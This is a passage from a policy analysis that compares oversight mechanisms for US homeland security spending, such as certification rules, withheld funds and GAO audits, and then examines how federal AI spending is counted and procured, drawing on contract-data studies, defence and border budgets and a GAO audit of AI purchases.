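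In 2012 the administration proposed merging 16 grant programmes into one, with a budget of $1.54 billion. DHS's *FY 2013 National Preparedness Grant Program Budget in Brief* (2012) said the aim was to "develop, sustain and leverage" capabilities after ten years and more than $35 billion. Much of the money would have to go towards sustaining capabilities, which meant accepting upkeep as a federal expense. Congress refused the merger twice, partly because it had not authorised the new programme and thought the plan lacked detail. Mayer blamed the groups that each had their own programme to protect.

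The cut from 64 urban areas to 31 in 2012 could have shown whether the seed money had worked as Congress intended. The test was whether the 33 areas that lost their grants kept their teams and equipment going, or had them only while Washington paid. But FEMA had no reliable record of what the earlier grants had built, so it had no baseline for measuring what cities dropped. Several cities lobbied to get the money back, but that doesn't show whether they had kept the capability.

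The cut also made possible a version of the comparison The Daily Signal had asked for. DHS chooses UASI areas by assessing their risk. A few years after the cut, FEMA could have compared areas just above the cut-off with areas just below it, checking how many still had a working rescue team and who was paying for it.

The National Homeland Security Consortium's *2018 Homeland Security Grant ROI Report* (2018) describes a later survey in which grant recipients asked every state and 50 current and former UASI areas what the grants had achieved and what would happen, or had happened, without them. Forty states but only 19 urban areas replied, and officials who valued the money had more reason to answer. The consortium's *Homeland Security Grant Return on Investment Case Study Addendum* (2019) added three case studies. They were meant to illustrate the benefits of the grants, so they are weak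 evidence of how often grants failed.

### What survives in 2026

Most of the grant system still exists. The Congressional Research Service's *State and Local Homeland Security* (2026) lists 12 DHS preparedness programmes and puts their fiscal 2025 total at about $1.7 billion, although its figures for the individual programmes add up to at least $1.9 billion. UASI received $553.5 million, down from an average of about $710 million a year in its first decade. After inflation, the programme is roughly half its former size.

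The purposes of the grants have changed more than their structure. Nonprofit organisations at high risk of attack received $274.5 million for security in 2025, more than ports, public transport, buses and Amtrak combined. Two newer programmes pay for cybersecurity. These changes leave less money for maintaining what the earlier grants bought, though they may well be a sensible response to new threats.

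The money has also become less predictable. In early 2025 President Trump ordered a review of federal grants, and some states complained that the government was delaying or withholding their homeland security money. FEMA did not invite applications for most of the programmes until July, less than three months before the fiscal year ended. It then made the cuts over immigration policy that a judge ruled unlawful in December. When a grant is late, a city can usually keep using the radios it has already installed, but it may lose an analyst or trainer whose salary depends on the money.

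FEMA's place in DHS is also uncertain. As of January 2026, a House bill would have moved the agency out of DHS and given DHS a year to decide how to manage the grants. Another would have set detailed criteria for dividing the money, fixed deadlines and given recipients longer to spend it. The longer spending period would help with upkeep, since maintenance and training rarely fit into a single budget year.

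### What the lasting items had in common

Capabilities lasted best in organisations that used them regularly. The Coast Guard rescues people all year. Boston's ambulance service managed the radio network itself, and the city's hospitals practised their emergency command system for every marathon. Regular use reveals faults while there is time to fix them, and it gives someone a reason to keep paying. Nobody regularly used the masks, spare ventilators and plans for emergency shelters, so neglect went unnoticed until an emergency.

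Even so, some things that nobody uses in normal times, such as smallpox vaccine, are worth having. They need a replacement budget and an inspector, because they don't get the ordinary use that would reveal faults and prompt replacement.

Three emergencies are too few to prove any of this. They became test cases because they were famous, and people choose among them to suit their argument. FEMA's leaders cited Boston, while critics of the focus on terrorism cited Katrina. The better result in Boston does not show that the country improved between 2005 and 2013, because Boston had 60 critical patients and undamaged hospitals, while Katrina left tens of thousands of people needing rescue in a flooded region. Knowing which capabilities worked also makes it easy to find a feature they share.

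FEMA has since tried a more careful approach. Its *Grant Effectiveness Case Study* (2020) examined how Hawaii had used grants to fill gaps and how those purchases affected the response to a hurricane, but it covered only one state. If FEMA recorded in advance what each large grant should enable a state to do, and checked after every major disaster whether the state could do it, its evaluations would include failures as well as successes.

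## Which oversight mechanisms changed decisions

An evaluation is of little use if nobody acts on it, so one way to compare oversight mechanisms is to check whether a decision about money or design changed after a finding, and how soon. Auditors told FEMA for years that it could not measure what its grants achieved, and the grants continued much as before. In other cases, DHS dropped a purchase or Congress took money back.

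### The certification rule for radiation monitors

The strongest case is the rule on the new radiation monitors for trucks. GAO warned in March 2006 that the prototypes had beaten the old monitors in some tests and only matched them in others. DHS's nuclear detection office produced a cost-benefit analysis in May that favoured buying the new monitors, and in July it awarded contracts, planning to install 80 quickly and about 1,400 eventually. GAO rejected the analysis in October. That month Congress barred DHS from obligating the year's money for full-scale purchases until the secretary certified "a significant increase in operational effectiveness", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal Program*.

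Congress passed a law seven months after GAO's first warning. The rule blocked only the large purchase of monitors, which would have been hard to reverse, and left the office free to develop and test them.

Congress renewed the rule every year and tightened it. From fiscal 2008, the secretary had to consult the National Academy of Sciences before certifying the monitors, and had to certify them separately for first and second inspections. The fiscal 2010 version also covered money from any other act.

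But Congress never defined a "significant increase", so in July 2008 DHS wrote its own definition in a memorandum of less than two pages. Two of its six criteria required the new monitors only to do as well as the old ones, and none covered cost or reliability. GAO called this a low bar. DHS's partial answer was that the old monitors were already expected to detect some materials every time. Still, any later secretary could have rewritten the memorandum without asking Congress.

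The criterion that mattered most required the new monitors to cut second inspections by 80 percent, a demanding target that they missed at working ports. DHS then dropped its plan to use them for first inspections, which, according to GAO, reduced the planned cost from at least $2 billion to about $350 million. DHS cancelled the rest of the program in 2011, nearly five years after Congress passed the certification rule, and never certified the monitors.

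Congress barred DHS from buying advanced spectroscopic portals, a type of radiation monitor, at full scale until the secretary certified that they would significantly increase operational effectiveness. Without that rule, DHS would probably have bought many more of them. The Congressional Research Service reported in December 2010 that the department's nuclear detection office considered the existing test results good enough to show such an increase, but the rule left that judgment to the secretary.

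The cancellation had other causes besides the rule. Warren Stern, then the office's director, told a House subcommittee that the National Academies' critical report had been a main factor. Government Executive reports that he also cited outdated requirements and rival products that companies had since developed. There was also a shortage of helium-3, a gas the monitors used to detect neutrons. The rule kept DHS from committing billions of dollars before these problems became clear, but it did not save what DHS spent on developing and testing the monitors.

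### Withholding money from SBInet

The same 2006 law put a different kind of condition on SBInet. DHS could not obligate $950 million of the money for border fencing and technology until the two appropriations committees had received and approved a spending plan (U.S. House of Representatives, *Making Appropriations for the Department of Homeland Security*, 2006). The plan had to meet nine conditions, including a review by GAO. Harold Rogers, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, said, "They won't get the money until we see the plan" (Congressional Record, *Conference Report on H.R. 5441, Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2007*, 2006).

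Congress used the same device again in the *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2008*, this time with 15 conditions. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection's Secure Border Initiative* gives the amounts for 2009, and its *U.S. Customs and Border Protection's Border Security Fencing, Infrastructure and Technology* gives those for 2010.

| Fiscal year | Money for border fencing and technology | Amount withheld | Share withheld |
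|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $1,188 million | $950 million | 80% |
| 2008 | $1,225 million | $650 million | 53% |
| 2009 | $775 million | $400 million | 52% |
| 2010 | $800 million | $75 million | 9% |

The threat led DHS to submit its first plan quickly, in December 2006, two months after the law passed. GAO briefed the committees' staff within nine days. GAO found that the plan met four conditions, partly met four and did not meet one. The plan set aside about $790 million for the Tucson area but did not divide the money between fences, sensors and towers. It also did not connect individual activities to the programme's goals. Officials told GAO that this connection was intuitive.

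DHS could meet a legal condition without getting much independent oversight. The law required it to certify that an independent company was under contract to check the work. DHS did so, and GAO counted the condition as met, although the company was also helping to run parts of the programme that it might have to check.

GAO also warned that DHS was carrying out too many interdependent tasks at once and recommended that it reconsider. DHS agreed, but sixteen months after GAO published that advice, DHS ordered towers for two sites before their components had been formally tested, which was the kind of risk GAO had described.

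The plans did not obviously improve. The 2009 plan met three of 12 conditions and partly met the other nine, according to Washington Technology's *SBInet spending plan falls short* (2009), but the conditions had changed, so the scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. The committees must have learned more about SBInet than they otherwise would have, but it is hard to identify any part of its design that changed because they withheld funds.

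The two rules worked differently mainly because DHS could get the radiation monitors certified only if they performed well enough, whereas SBInet's conditions mostly concerned plans, staffing and procedures. A programme can meet conditions like these even if its cameras reach only half their intended range.

The appropriators also wanted SBInet built. In the speech in which Rogers promised to withhold the money, he said it would speed up control of the borders, which he called "an unquestioned necessity since 9/11". A committee that wants a border system soon will struggle to withhold most of the budget for long.

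Congress used similar holds on other DHS projects. In 2003 appropriators released money for US-VISIT, a system for recording foreign visitors, in instalments of $42 million and $75 million and withheld another $252 million, according to Route Fifty's *Congress withholds U.S. Visit funds* (2003). Instalments give a committee several chances to respond to how an agency spends the money. For fiscal 2009, Congress withheld $550 million of the $1 billion for new Coast Guard ships and aircraft, according to Washington Technology's *Congress puts hold on DHS projects* (2008).

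### The 2010 audit and the SBInet freeze

An audit of SBInet in 2010 seems to have had an effect much faster. On March 16, Janet Napolitano froze spending beyond the first two sites, eleven days after DHS received a draft in which GAO recommended almost exactly that. She also moved $35 million of stimulus money from SBInet to other border technology. Congress took back part of the frozen money five months after the draft, and SBInet was cancelled five months after that. GAO did not release the audit until June, so anyone comparing publication dates would wrongly conclude that it had no influence on the freeze.

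The eleven-day gap makes the audit look more influential than it was. Napolitano had ordered her own review in January, and GAO had been discussing SBInet's problems with DHS since August 2007. Nextgov's *Napolitano freezes spending for high-tech border security project* (2010) reports that President Obama had proposed cutting the wider border programme's budget by 28 percent, and that the freeze came two days before a House hearing at which GAO was expected to criticise SBInet. GAO's draft probably helped determine when Napolitano acted and what she froze. The freeze came more than three years after GAO first reviewed the spending plan.

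### GAO's High-Risk List

GAO also keeps a High-Risk List of government operations that are especially vulnerable to fraud, waste and mismanagement or that need an overhaul. It updates the list every two years, at the start of each Congress. An agency must meet five published criteria to get off the list: committed leaders, enough staff and money, a plan to correct the causes of the problem, monitoring of whether the plan works, and demonstrated progress.

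GAO put DHS on its High-Risk List in January 2003 because the new department had to combine 22 agencies, several of which already had serious management problems. In 2013 GAO narrowed the entry to the management of purchasing, information technology, finance and staffing. By 2021 DHS had met three of the five criteria for removal, according to HSToday, but it still lacked sufficient resources and had not demonstrated enough progress.

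The latest edition of GAO's High-Risk List, from February 2025, still includes DHS, but only for information technology and financial management. Currie (2025), in *Department of Homeland Security*, told a House subcommittee that auditors had approved the department's accounts for 12 years in a row. In those years, they never approved the controls meant to keep the accounts reliable. DHS aims to fix the controls by November 2029, almost 27 years after GAO first listed the department. In 2025, GAO also added federal disaster assistance, much of which FEMA runs.

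Anyone can use the list to track DHS's progress against the same criteria over two decades, which FEMA's preparedness goals don't allow because they kept changing. DHS's entry has narrowed, which suggests that its management improved. But a listing does not stop a contract or hold back any money, and DHS might have made many of the same improvements anyway as it matured.

Agencies can get off GAO's High-Risk List. Defense Daily's *GAO Removes Terrorism-Related Information Sharing Program From High-Risk List* reports one removal in 2017, twelve years after GAO had listed the subject. The removal shows that agencies had set up better arrangements for sharing information. GAO's criteria are about management, so the removal is not evidence that the sharing prevented attacks.

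GAO's figures on its individual recommendations look more impressive. Currie reported that DHS had implemented 84 percent of those GAO made four years earlier, compared with 70 percent across the government. But the 84 percent can include recommended changes that DHS never made. For example, GAO had recommended that DHS fix SBInet's master schedule, validate its requirements and estimate its full cost. DHS cancelled the programme instead, which was a sensible response, and GAO recorded the recommendations as implemented.

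The rate also counts small and large recommendations equally. In August 2024, GAO identified 37 open recommendations as most important for DHS, and nine months later DHS had carried out six of them, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025). This is a harsh test because GAO chooses only from recommendations that DHS has not yet carried out, but it gives a better idea of how slowly difficult changes happen.

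Some recommendations do save money. In 2017 GAO identified 18 Coast Guard boat stations that duplicated others and estimated that closing them would save $290 million over 20 years. By February 2025 DHS had ordered five consolidated and saved about $10 million. Closing a boat station upsets people who live nearby, which may explain why a fairly simple recommendation still hadn't mostly been carried out after seven years.

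### Reports, late audits and hearings

Congress also relied heavily on agencies to report on themselves. Its 2005 spending law for DHS required 169 reports, more than three a week, and by May DHS was late with 123, according to Government Executive's *Full House panel backs effort to slash Homeland Security funds* (2005). DHS deserved some of the blame, but Congress probably could not have made much use of 169 reports even if all had arrived on time. House appropriators also proposed taking $100,000 a day from TSA until it tripled the share of cargo it screened, which over a full year would have cost TSA less than 1 percent of its budget.

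The nuclear detection office made a good decision about a new cargo scanner but reported it badly. In 2007, two years after starting work on the scanner, the office gave up plans to buy it because the machines would not fit in the inspection lanes at ports. According to GAO, the office turned the project into research. The decision came faster than any of the outside interventions in SBInet or the radiation monitors. But officials later agreed with GAO that their budget requests had been unclear about the scanner, so Congress could not rely on those requests to find out what the office had decided.

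Audits published years after the money is spent cannot change that spending. The inspector general's review of the screener hiring contract came out more than two years after the hiring, and Canada's auditor general reported on anti-terrorism money four years after the period he examined. Such audits can still improve the next programme if officials study them, but DHS had no reliable way to ensure this. Its guidance called for a review of lessons immediately after a cancellation, yet the nuclear detection office did not plan one for the radiation monitors until a senior DHS official ordered it. The review appeared in November 2012, two years after the last test. One of its 32 lessons was that a programme should move to the next stage when it has met the criteria for the current one, regardless of schedule. DHS could not show GAO a similar review for any other cancelled programme.

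Too many committees could hold hearings on homeland security. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that DHS's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees, and it urged each house of Congress to make one committee mainly responsible for homeland security. Both houses named a committee for homeland security but left the Coast Guard and immigration largely with older committees. Later counts of the committees and subcommittees involved exceeded 100.

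The 2006 spending law required DHS to send its long-term border strategy to six committees and its cargo security strategy to five. Preparing for so many committees takes officials' time, and a department that gets conflicting instructions can choose the ones it prefers. The appropriators were better organised, because in 2003 each house put most of DHS's budget under a single subcommittee. Those subcommittees wrote the rules on the radiation monitors and SBInet.

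Fusion centers show how much the other committees could miss. Senate investigators found little useful intelligence in the centers' reports, and they faulted Congress as well as DHS. They acknowledged that Congress had urged the department to continue or expand its support without enough oversight of what the centers produced. By then the federal government had been supporting the centers for about nine years. Better-coordinated committees might have asked about the centers' output sooner, but they might still have disagreed, as the investigators and their own parent committee did.

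Hearings sometimes gave officials a deadline. Napolitano froze SBInet's money two days before one hearing, and Stern announced the end of the radiation monitor program at another. DHS had largely given up on the monitors by then. Tara O'Toole, its head of science, told a House panel that the department had not scheduled their final tests because "we don't think we're going to procure this", according to Defense Daily. A hearing can force a department to admit a decision it has been putting off, but is unlikely to produce the test results behind it.

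### The case for speed

The officials running the surge had good reasons to resist delay. SBInet's manager told GAO that the office had not finished setting up its management processes because it had prioritized an accelerated schedule. Congress had asked for that speed. Rogers wanted control of the borders in less than five years, and his committee's law gave DHS 60 days to write a plan for spending more than a billion dollars.

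Conditions on funding can also delay equipment that works. By December 2005 DHS had installed 670 of the older radiation monitors and was unlikely to reach its goal of 3,034 by September 2009. GAO attributed the delay partly to DHS's own lengthy review of the information it gave Congress before funds were released, and ports still waiting for monitors were less protected in the meantime.

Cancelling the new monitors also had a drawback. Dan Lungren, who chaired the subcommittee that heard Stern's announcement, worried that the existing equipment would not catch smuggled nuclear material. Stern admitted that the old monitors would never identify it as well as the new ones could.

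The cost of delay depends on whether the equipment works. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that terrorists detonate a smuggled nuclear bomb in a major port, causing $1 trillion in damage, and that new monitors would remove a tenth of that risk. Each year of delay would then cost $100 million on average, or $1 billion if the chance were one in 100. But if the monitors removed none of the risk, delay would cost nothing, and rushing to buy them could waste more than $2 billion. Officials cannot know whether the monitors work without testing them, so urgency is a reason to test sooner rather than skip the test.

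The nuclear detection office and the border agency ran five rounds of tests between 2007 and 2010, each lasting about two months or less. Much of the delay came from repeating the badly designed tests of 2007 and fixing the faults that later tests revealed. If the office had run the better tests of 2008 a year earlier, it could have had a credible answer sooner under the same rule.

Congress could also have made waiting less harmful by allowing limited use from the start. The National Academies recommended installing a few of the monitors DHS already had to learn from them, and the fiscal 2010 law allowed this. DHS hesitated, but after the cancellation it put five monitors at state weigh stations to collect data. Running a few new machines beside the old ones exposes any faults and, if the new machines work, gives ports some extra protection.

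### The mechanisms compared

These cases cannot show how often each mechanism works. GAO tends to examine programmes that already worry Congress, so its reports contain more failures than a random sample would. The cases may also understate the harm oversight does, because a delayed good purchase is harder to notice than a blocked bad one. Several mechanisms often operated at once, especially in SBInet, so the times in the table show only how long after a finding or rule each decision came, not whether that finding or rule caused it.

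| Mechanism | Case | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on full purchase until certification | New radiation monitors | DHS never certified them, and cancelled the programme | 7 months from GAO's warning to the law, then almost 5 years to cancellation |
| Money withheld until committees approve a plan | SBInet | DHS wrote yearly plans, with no clear change in design | 2 months for the first plan |
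| Audit during the programme | SBInet | Napolitano froze further spending, and Congress took back $100 million | 11 days from GAO's draft to the freeze, but over 3 years from its first review |
| Agency's own decision | Cargo scanner | The nuclear detection office dropped the purchase and kept the research | About 2 years from the start of work |
| GAO recommendation | Coast Guard boat stations | DHS ordered the consolidation of 5 of 18 | Up to 7 years |
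| High-Risk List | DHS management | GAO narrowed the entry but kept DHS on the list | 22 years by the 2025 edition |
| Audit after the spending | Canada's anti-terrorism money | The Treasury Board Secretariat reconstructed most of the missing figures | 4 years from the end of the period to the audit |
| Agency reports to Congress | DHS's 169 reports for fiscal 2005 | 123 were late, and House appropriators proposed penalties | Within the fiscal year |
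| Committee investigation | Fusion centers | The parent committee rejected the findings, and federal support continued | About 9 years from the first federal support to the report |

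## What is counted and bought as public AI spending

Congress could block the new radiation monitors because they were a distinct product that it could name in a law. AI spending is harder to single out because it may go to a research grant, a chatbot contract or one feature of a payroll system, and no single account covers all of it. Anyone estimating the US government's total AI spending has to work from budget requests, contract descriptions or agencies' own lists, and these sources produce very different totals.

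### Why the totals differ

Agencies do not report their AI research budgets consistently. SCSP, a think tank that studies technology competition, tried to trace five years of federal funding for AI research and found no standard, timely record of what Congress had authorised and appropriated (SCSP, 2024). Late budgets made this harder, because agencies often run for months on the previous year's funding before they know what each programme will get.

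Contract records cover purchases but leave out the government's own staff and most research grants. Their accuracy also depends on the descriptions officials enter. A contract that mentions AI once may count entirely as AI spending, even if most of the money pays for ordinary computing.

Software that merely contains AI can be missed by both counts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs federal buildings and buys goods and services for other agencies, bought a program for tracking equipment maintenance. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the vendor added a chatbot GSA had not asked for. Counting the whole purchase as AI spending would be misleading, but leaving it out would miss an AI system the government now uses.

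### Contracts that mention AI

The best-known count comes from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 489 new contracts in the year to August 2023. They reported that agencies had obligated $675 million, up from $261 million in the previous count. The potential value of the awards, the most the government could pay under them, rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion.

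Most of that $4.6 billion was in contracts on which agencies had not yet obligated any money. Of these, 226 had a limit of $15 million and 25 had a limit of $30 million. Together they made up about $4.1 billion, or nine-tenths of the total. Larson and colleagues suspected that officials had set these contracts at the largest amount they were allowed to sign for. If so, the increase of almost 1,200 percent in potential value that TIME and others reported mostly reflected those signing limits.

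The search may also have matched company names. In the earlier round, AI Solutions had the most contracts, with 69 of the 472, and AI Signal Research had the highest contract value. Some of their work may well have involved AI, but a match on the letters "AI" is not enough to show that.

The 2026 round used the same method. Denford and colleagues found 1,743 contracts between September 2023 and March 2026, with a potential value of $91.8 billion. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion, only 8 percent of that value. The Defense Department accounted for $90.7 billion of the potential value, leaving about $1.1 billion for all other agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services had $138 million and NASA had $45 million.

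These figures do not give a yearly growth rate. The 2026 round covers about two and a half years, so its obligations come to roughly $2.9 billion a year. The 2024 round was originally reported as covering one year, but the 2026 article says it covered about twenty months. The 2026 article's breakdown by industry also repeats the dollar figures from 2024, so it does not show what the newer contracts bought.

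Estimates of AI spending depend heavily on the counting method. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), by Deltek, which sells market information to government contractors, put AI contract obligations at $5.6 billion over three fiscal years, or almost $1.9 billion a year. Deltek found that obligations grew 6 percent over the period, while the Brookings study found that they more than doubled. Deltek also attributed 72 percent of obligations to the Defense Department, compared with the department's 99 percent share of potential value in the 2026 Brookings figures.

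| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larson and colleagues | Year to August 2023 | Obligations | $675 million |
| Larson and colleagues | Year to August 2023 | Potential value | $4.6 billion |
| Deltek | Fiscal 2022 to 2024 | Obligations | $5.6 billion |
| Denford and colleagues | September 2023 to March 2026 | Obligations | $7.2 billion |
| Denford and colleagues | September 2023 to March 2026 | Potential value | $91.8 billion |

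A contract's potential value is worth publishing because it shows how much an agency could spend without signing a new contract. But obligations are a better measure of what the government has bought so far.

### AI in defence and border budgets

The fiscal 2027 request from the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has several large totals that include AI. The department's official overview lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". The trade site MeriTalk reports $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control together. Breaking Defense (2026) reports $54.6 billion for a group that develops drones and other autonomous weapons. These figures can't simply be added together because the categories may overlap. The MeriTalk figure also includes command networks, which armed forces need with or without AI.

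A comparison with the previous year is useful if it covers the same work. The drone group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, so the request is about 240 times as large. But the group had absorbed an earlier drone programme, Replicator, and a fair baseline would include whatever the department was already spending on similar drones elsewhere. The trade site Defence Blog highlighted a $4.2 billion budget line for military AI infrastructure that had no funding in either of the two previous years. This suggests new money, although a new budget line can also fund an existing project.

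Much of this money was also far from certain. Only $1 billion of the drone group's request was in the department's base budget, and all $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget laws by a simple majority. The reconciliation law that Congress passed in June 2026 had no defence section.

That law did include money for the border. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–98* (2026) gave CBP $3.45 billion for six purposes, and a similar section of the 2025 reconciliation law gave it $6.168 billion for eight. Both sections list AI among several things that CBP may buy as part of new inspection equipment. The 2025 purposes also include aircraft and boats, the initial screening of children who arrive alone, and the commemoration of events related to border security.

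Neither law says how much should go to AI. The split will emerge only from later spending plans and contracts, according to Biometric Update's *Congress opens $69.5 billion pipeline for border tech, biometric expansion*. Yet the summary in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the $6.168 billion as money for AI and innovative technologies. GAO put the 2025 law's AI money across all agencies at about $1.7 billion. Counting the border section in full would therefore give more than three times GAO's total for the whole law.

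Some items in the 2025 law are easier to track. MeriTalk lists $250 million for AI at Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, and $124 million for AI at a centre that manages weapons-testing facilities. Because each item has its own amount, an auditor can at least compare what Congress provided with what the department obligated.

The border sections define "autonomous" but not AI. CBP may use the money for surveillance towers only if it has tested and accepted them as able to detect, identify, classify and track things in real time without continuous human control. The towers may use AI, machine learning, computer vision "or other algorithms" to do this, so a tower could qualify without any AI. This rule is better than one based on a label because it requires the equipment to perform specific tasks.

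However, the definition requires accuracy without setting a figure. CBP could therefore lower its accuracy standard for the new towers without asking Congress, as DHS did with SBInet.

The rule also affects who can sell to the government. In July 2025 only the weapons company Anduril had towers that qualified, according to The Intercept's *Trump's Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* (2025). By April 2026 CBP had certified a second supplier, according to Intelligence Community News' *GDIT's autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that CBP was deploying 95 more autonomous towers. A DHS funding law extends a similar restriction to other border surveillance systems bought from one of CBP's accounts, according to Biometric Update. These restrictions give CBP a reason to buy a more complicated camera even when an ordinary one would do the job.

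This money is arriving while DHS is still rebuilding its purchasing oversight. GAO found that twelve of the department's 27 major programmes expect at least $14 billion from the 2025 law. DHS brought back at least one part of its dissolved oversight office in May 2026.

The Defense Department's much wider definition of AI covers machines that do things that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, making predictions or taking action. Read literally, that could include a decades-old autopilot. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit, reports that officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February. A broad definition may be sensible for safety rules, since an old targeting system can also kill the wrong person, but it is less useful for a budget because officials can count existing work as AI without changing anything.

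### GAO's audit of 13 purchases

GAO's April 2026 audit examined 13 AI purchases: four each from the Defense Department and DHS, three from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two from GSA. They ranged from face matching at airports to software that detects seizures. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025 and interviewed officials, including some at the Commerce Department. GAO picked the cases for variety, so they cannot show how common each problem is.

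Some purchases began with an agency's need. FEMA, for example, looked for a system that could help draft plans to protect communities from natural disasters. Others began when a vendor offered AI to an agency that had not asked for it, as with GSA's maintenance chatbot. GAO found advantages in both approaches. Starting from a need gives officials time to write suitable contract terms, but it can be slow. Accepting a vendor's offer can bring improvements sooner, but the contract may not cover what happens if the price rises or the model becomes less reliable.

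Starting with a need did not guarantee a good contract. To meet its deadlines, FEMA bought the planning system through an existing contract, which limited the terms it could add. As a result, it could not require the vendor to do more testing to improve the system.

Officials at all five agencies described the same six problem areas.

| Problem area | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Access to technical experts | VA staff struggled to write criteria for choosing a supplier of software for benefit claims |
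| Rights to data and intellectual property | FEMA could not share a model's damage assessments with federal and state partners because it had not obtained the rights |
| Slow purchasing methods | VA leaders said some contracts took two years to award |
| Requirements and contract terms | Officials on Maven, a military programme that finds possible targets in images, could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries |
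| Testing before and after purchase | NIST officials said there were no well-defined tests that worked for all AI |
| Prices and total cost | Vendors' proposals for an Army combat vehicle included AI licences at around $300,000 per vehicle per year |

The Army rejected that price, which would have come to more than $500 million a year across the fleet. A count of AI spending would not show this refusal, though the refusal may have saved more than most of the purchases cost.

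Maven's early problems resemble those of TSA's contract for hiring screeners. The Defense Department wanted results quickly and funded Maven without clear requirements, which left it with little in writing to hold the vendors to. Maven's managers later added performance measures to new contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before buying more. TSA might have benefited from doing the same with the puffers.

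USAi is GSA's platform for giving agencies access to several companies' chatbots. GSA expected most staff to use the chatbots only lightly, so it sought to pay by usage instead of buying every employee a licence that might go unused.

### The lessons that agencies did not write down

The audit's main finding was that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI. OMB had told agencies to share such knowledge through an online collection run by GSA, but the agencies' own policies did not require anyone to write it down. Officials told the auditors they had to work out on their own how to buy AI.

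VA tried software that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers. It dropped the software in January 2023, before full use, because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost. That was probably a good decision, but VA kept no record of the lessons, even though it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

FEMA made a similar mistake with a model that assessed storm damage from aerial images. Staff found that the model did not distinguish well between types of home. They told the vendor but did not document the problem. FEMA renewed the contract for another year, and by February 2026 it had retired both the damage model and the planning system. DHS had also been slow to record lessons after it cancelled the radiation monitors.

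All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons. In letters to GAO, DHS promised to finish by July 31, 2026, and VA by August 1, while the Defense Department and GSA gave no date. In mid-July, before either deadline, GAO still listed all four recommendations as open. It is unclear whether DHS and VA finished on time. DHS was months late on a related task, which is not encouraging. According to FedScoop, it posted its updated list of AI uses in July, though OMB's deadline was April 3.

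Progress on contract terms has been more visible. GSA issued a standard AI clause that became mandatory for its new contracts on October 19, 2026. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that lawyers and privacy advocates welcomed the clause's clearer protection for government data, though some worried about a vague provision on "ideological content". A standard clause saves each agency from writing its own, but it gives FEMA no way to learn that another office has already found a model unreliable.

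The Defense Department, which has most of the money, is also short of people to oversee it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the department's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of ten posts by February. Filling the other seven would cost very little compared with the $7.2 billion already obligated on AI contracts. In October GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

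### Audits in Europe

In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's budget, reported that the European Commission had raised its own spending on AI research, but that this had not attracted much more private money. The EU was aiming for €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment over the decade. The auditors criticised its targets as vague and unchanged since 2018, and it was unclear how much each country was supposed to contribute. The Commission also lacked a proper system for monitoring how its AI investments performed.

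In Britain, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in late 2023 and found that 37 percent were using AI, usually for only one or two purposes. In a March 2025 follow-up, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found no systematic way of collecting what departments had learned from their trials. GAO made a similar finding in the United States a year later.

The committee was also worried about old computer systems, which made up an estimated 28 percent of central government systems. Of the 72 that posed the highest risk, 21 still had no money for repairs. Departments may need to replace such systems before they can use AI well, but the replacements are not AI. A minister may still have a reason to count their cost as AI spending to reach a larger total, or to delay the work to get quick results elsewhere.

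### A $100 million announcement taken apart

Suppose an agency that pays benefits announces $100 million for AI, after reporting no AI spending the year before. At the end of the year, an auditor divides the money into four parts to separate new AI work from the rest.

| What the money was for | Announced | Obligated this year | Spent on the same work last year | Fits the fixed definition of AI? |
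|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud-detection models, previously called "data analytics" | $45 million | $45 million | $45 million | Yes |
| A payroll system that includes a chatbot | $25 million | $25 million | $0 | No |
| Computing time that the agency has not yet ordered | $10 million | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| A new system for reading medical records, with staff to test it | $20 million | $20 million | $0 | Yes |

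The auditor first counts obligations. Because the agency has signed nothing for the computing time, the total falls from $100 million to $90 million. The agency may still spend the other $10 million on something useful next year, but it should not announce that amount again as new money.

The auditor next compares the $90 million with what the agency spent on the same work last year. The accounts for individual projects show that the agency was already spending $45 million on fraud detection under another name, so spending rose by $45 million. If the auditor had counted only what was labeled AI last year, the increase would have seemed to be the full $90 million, because nothing had that label.

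The payroll system passes both checks because the agency bought it this year and had nothing like it before. Only a definition of AI can exclude it. For example, the auditor might count software as AI only if the agency bought it mainly for its AI functions. Under that rule, the payroll system is ordinary software, and $20 million remains.

OMB or the agency would need to set the definition before the announcement and apply it to both years. If the definition has to change, they should publish one year's figures under both the old and new definitions. GAO's 2002 audit of counterterrorism money made a similar comparison.

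Even the $20 million is only an estimate of how much spending the AI programme added. The true figure could be zero if the agency had already planned to buy the medical records system. It could be higher than $20 million if managers had been about to cancel the fraud-detection work and the AI programme saved it, because some of that $45 million would then be additional too. To find out, the auditor would need the agency's budget plans from before the announcement as well as last year's accounts.

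## Judging public spending on AI safety

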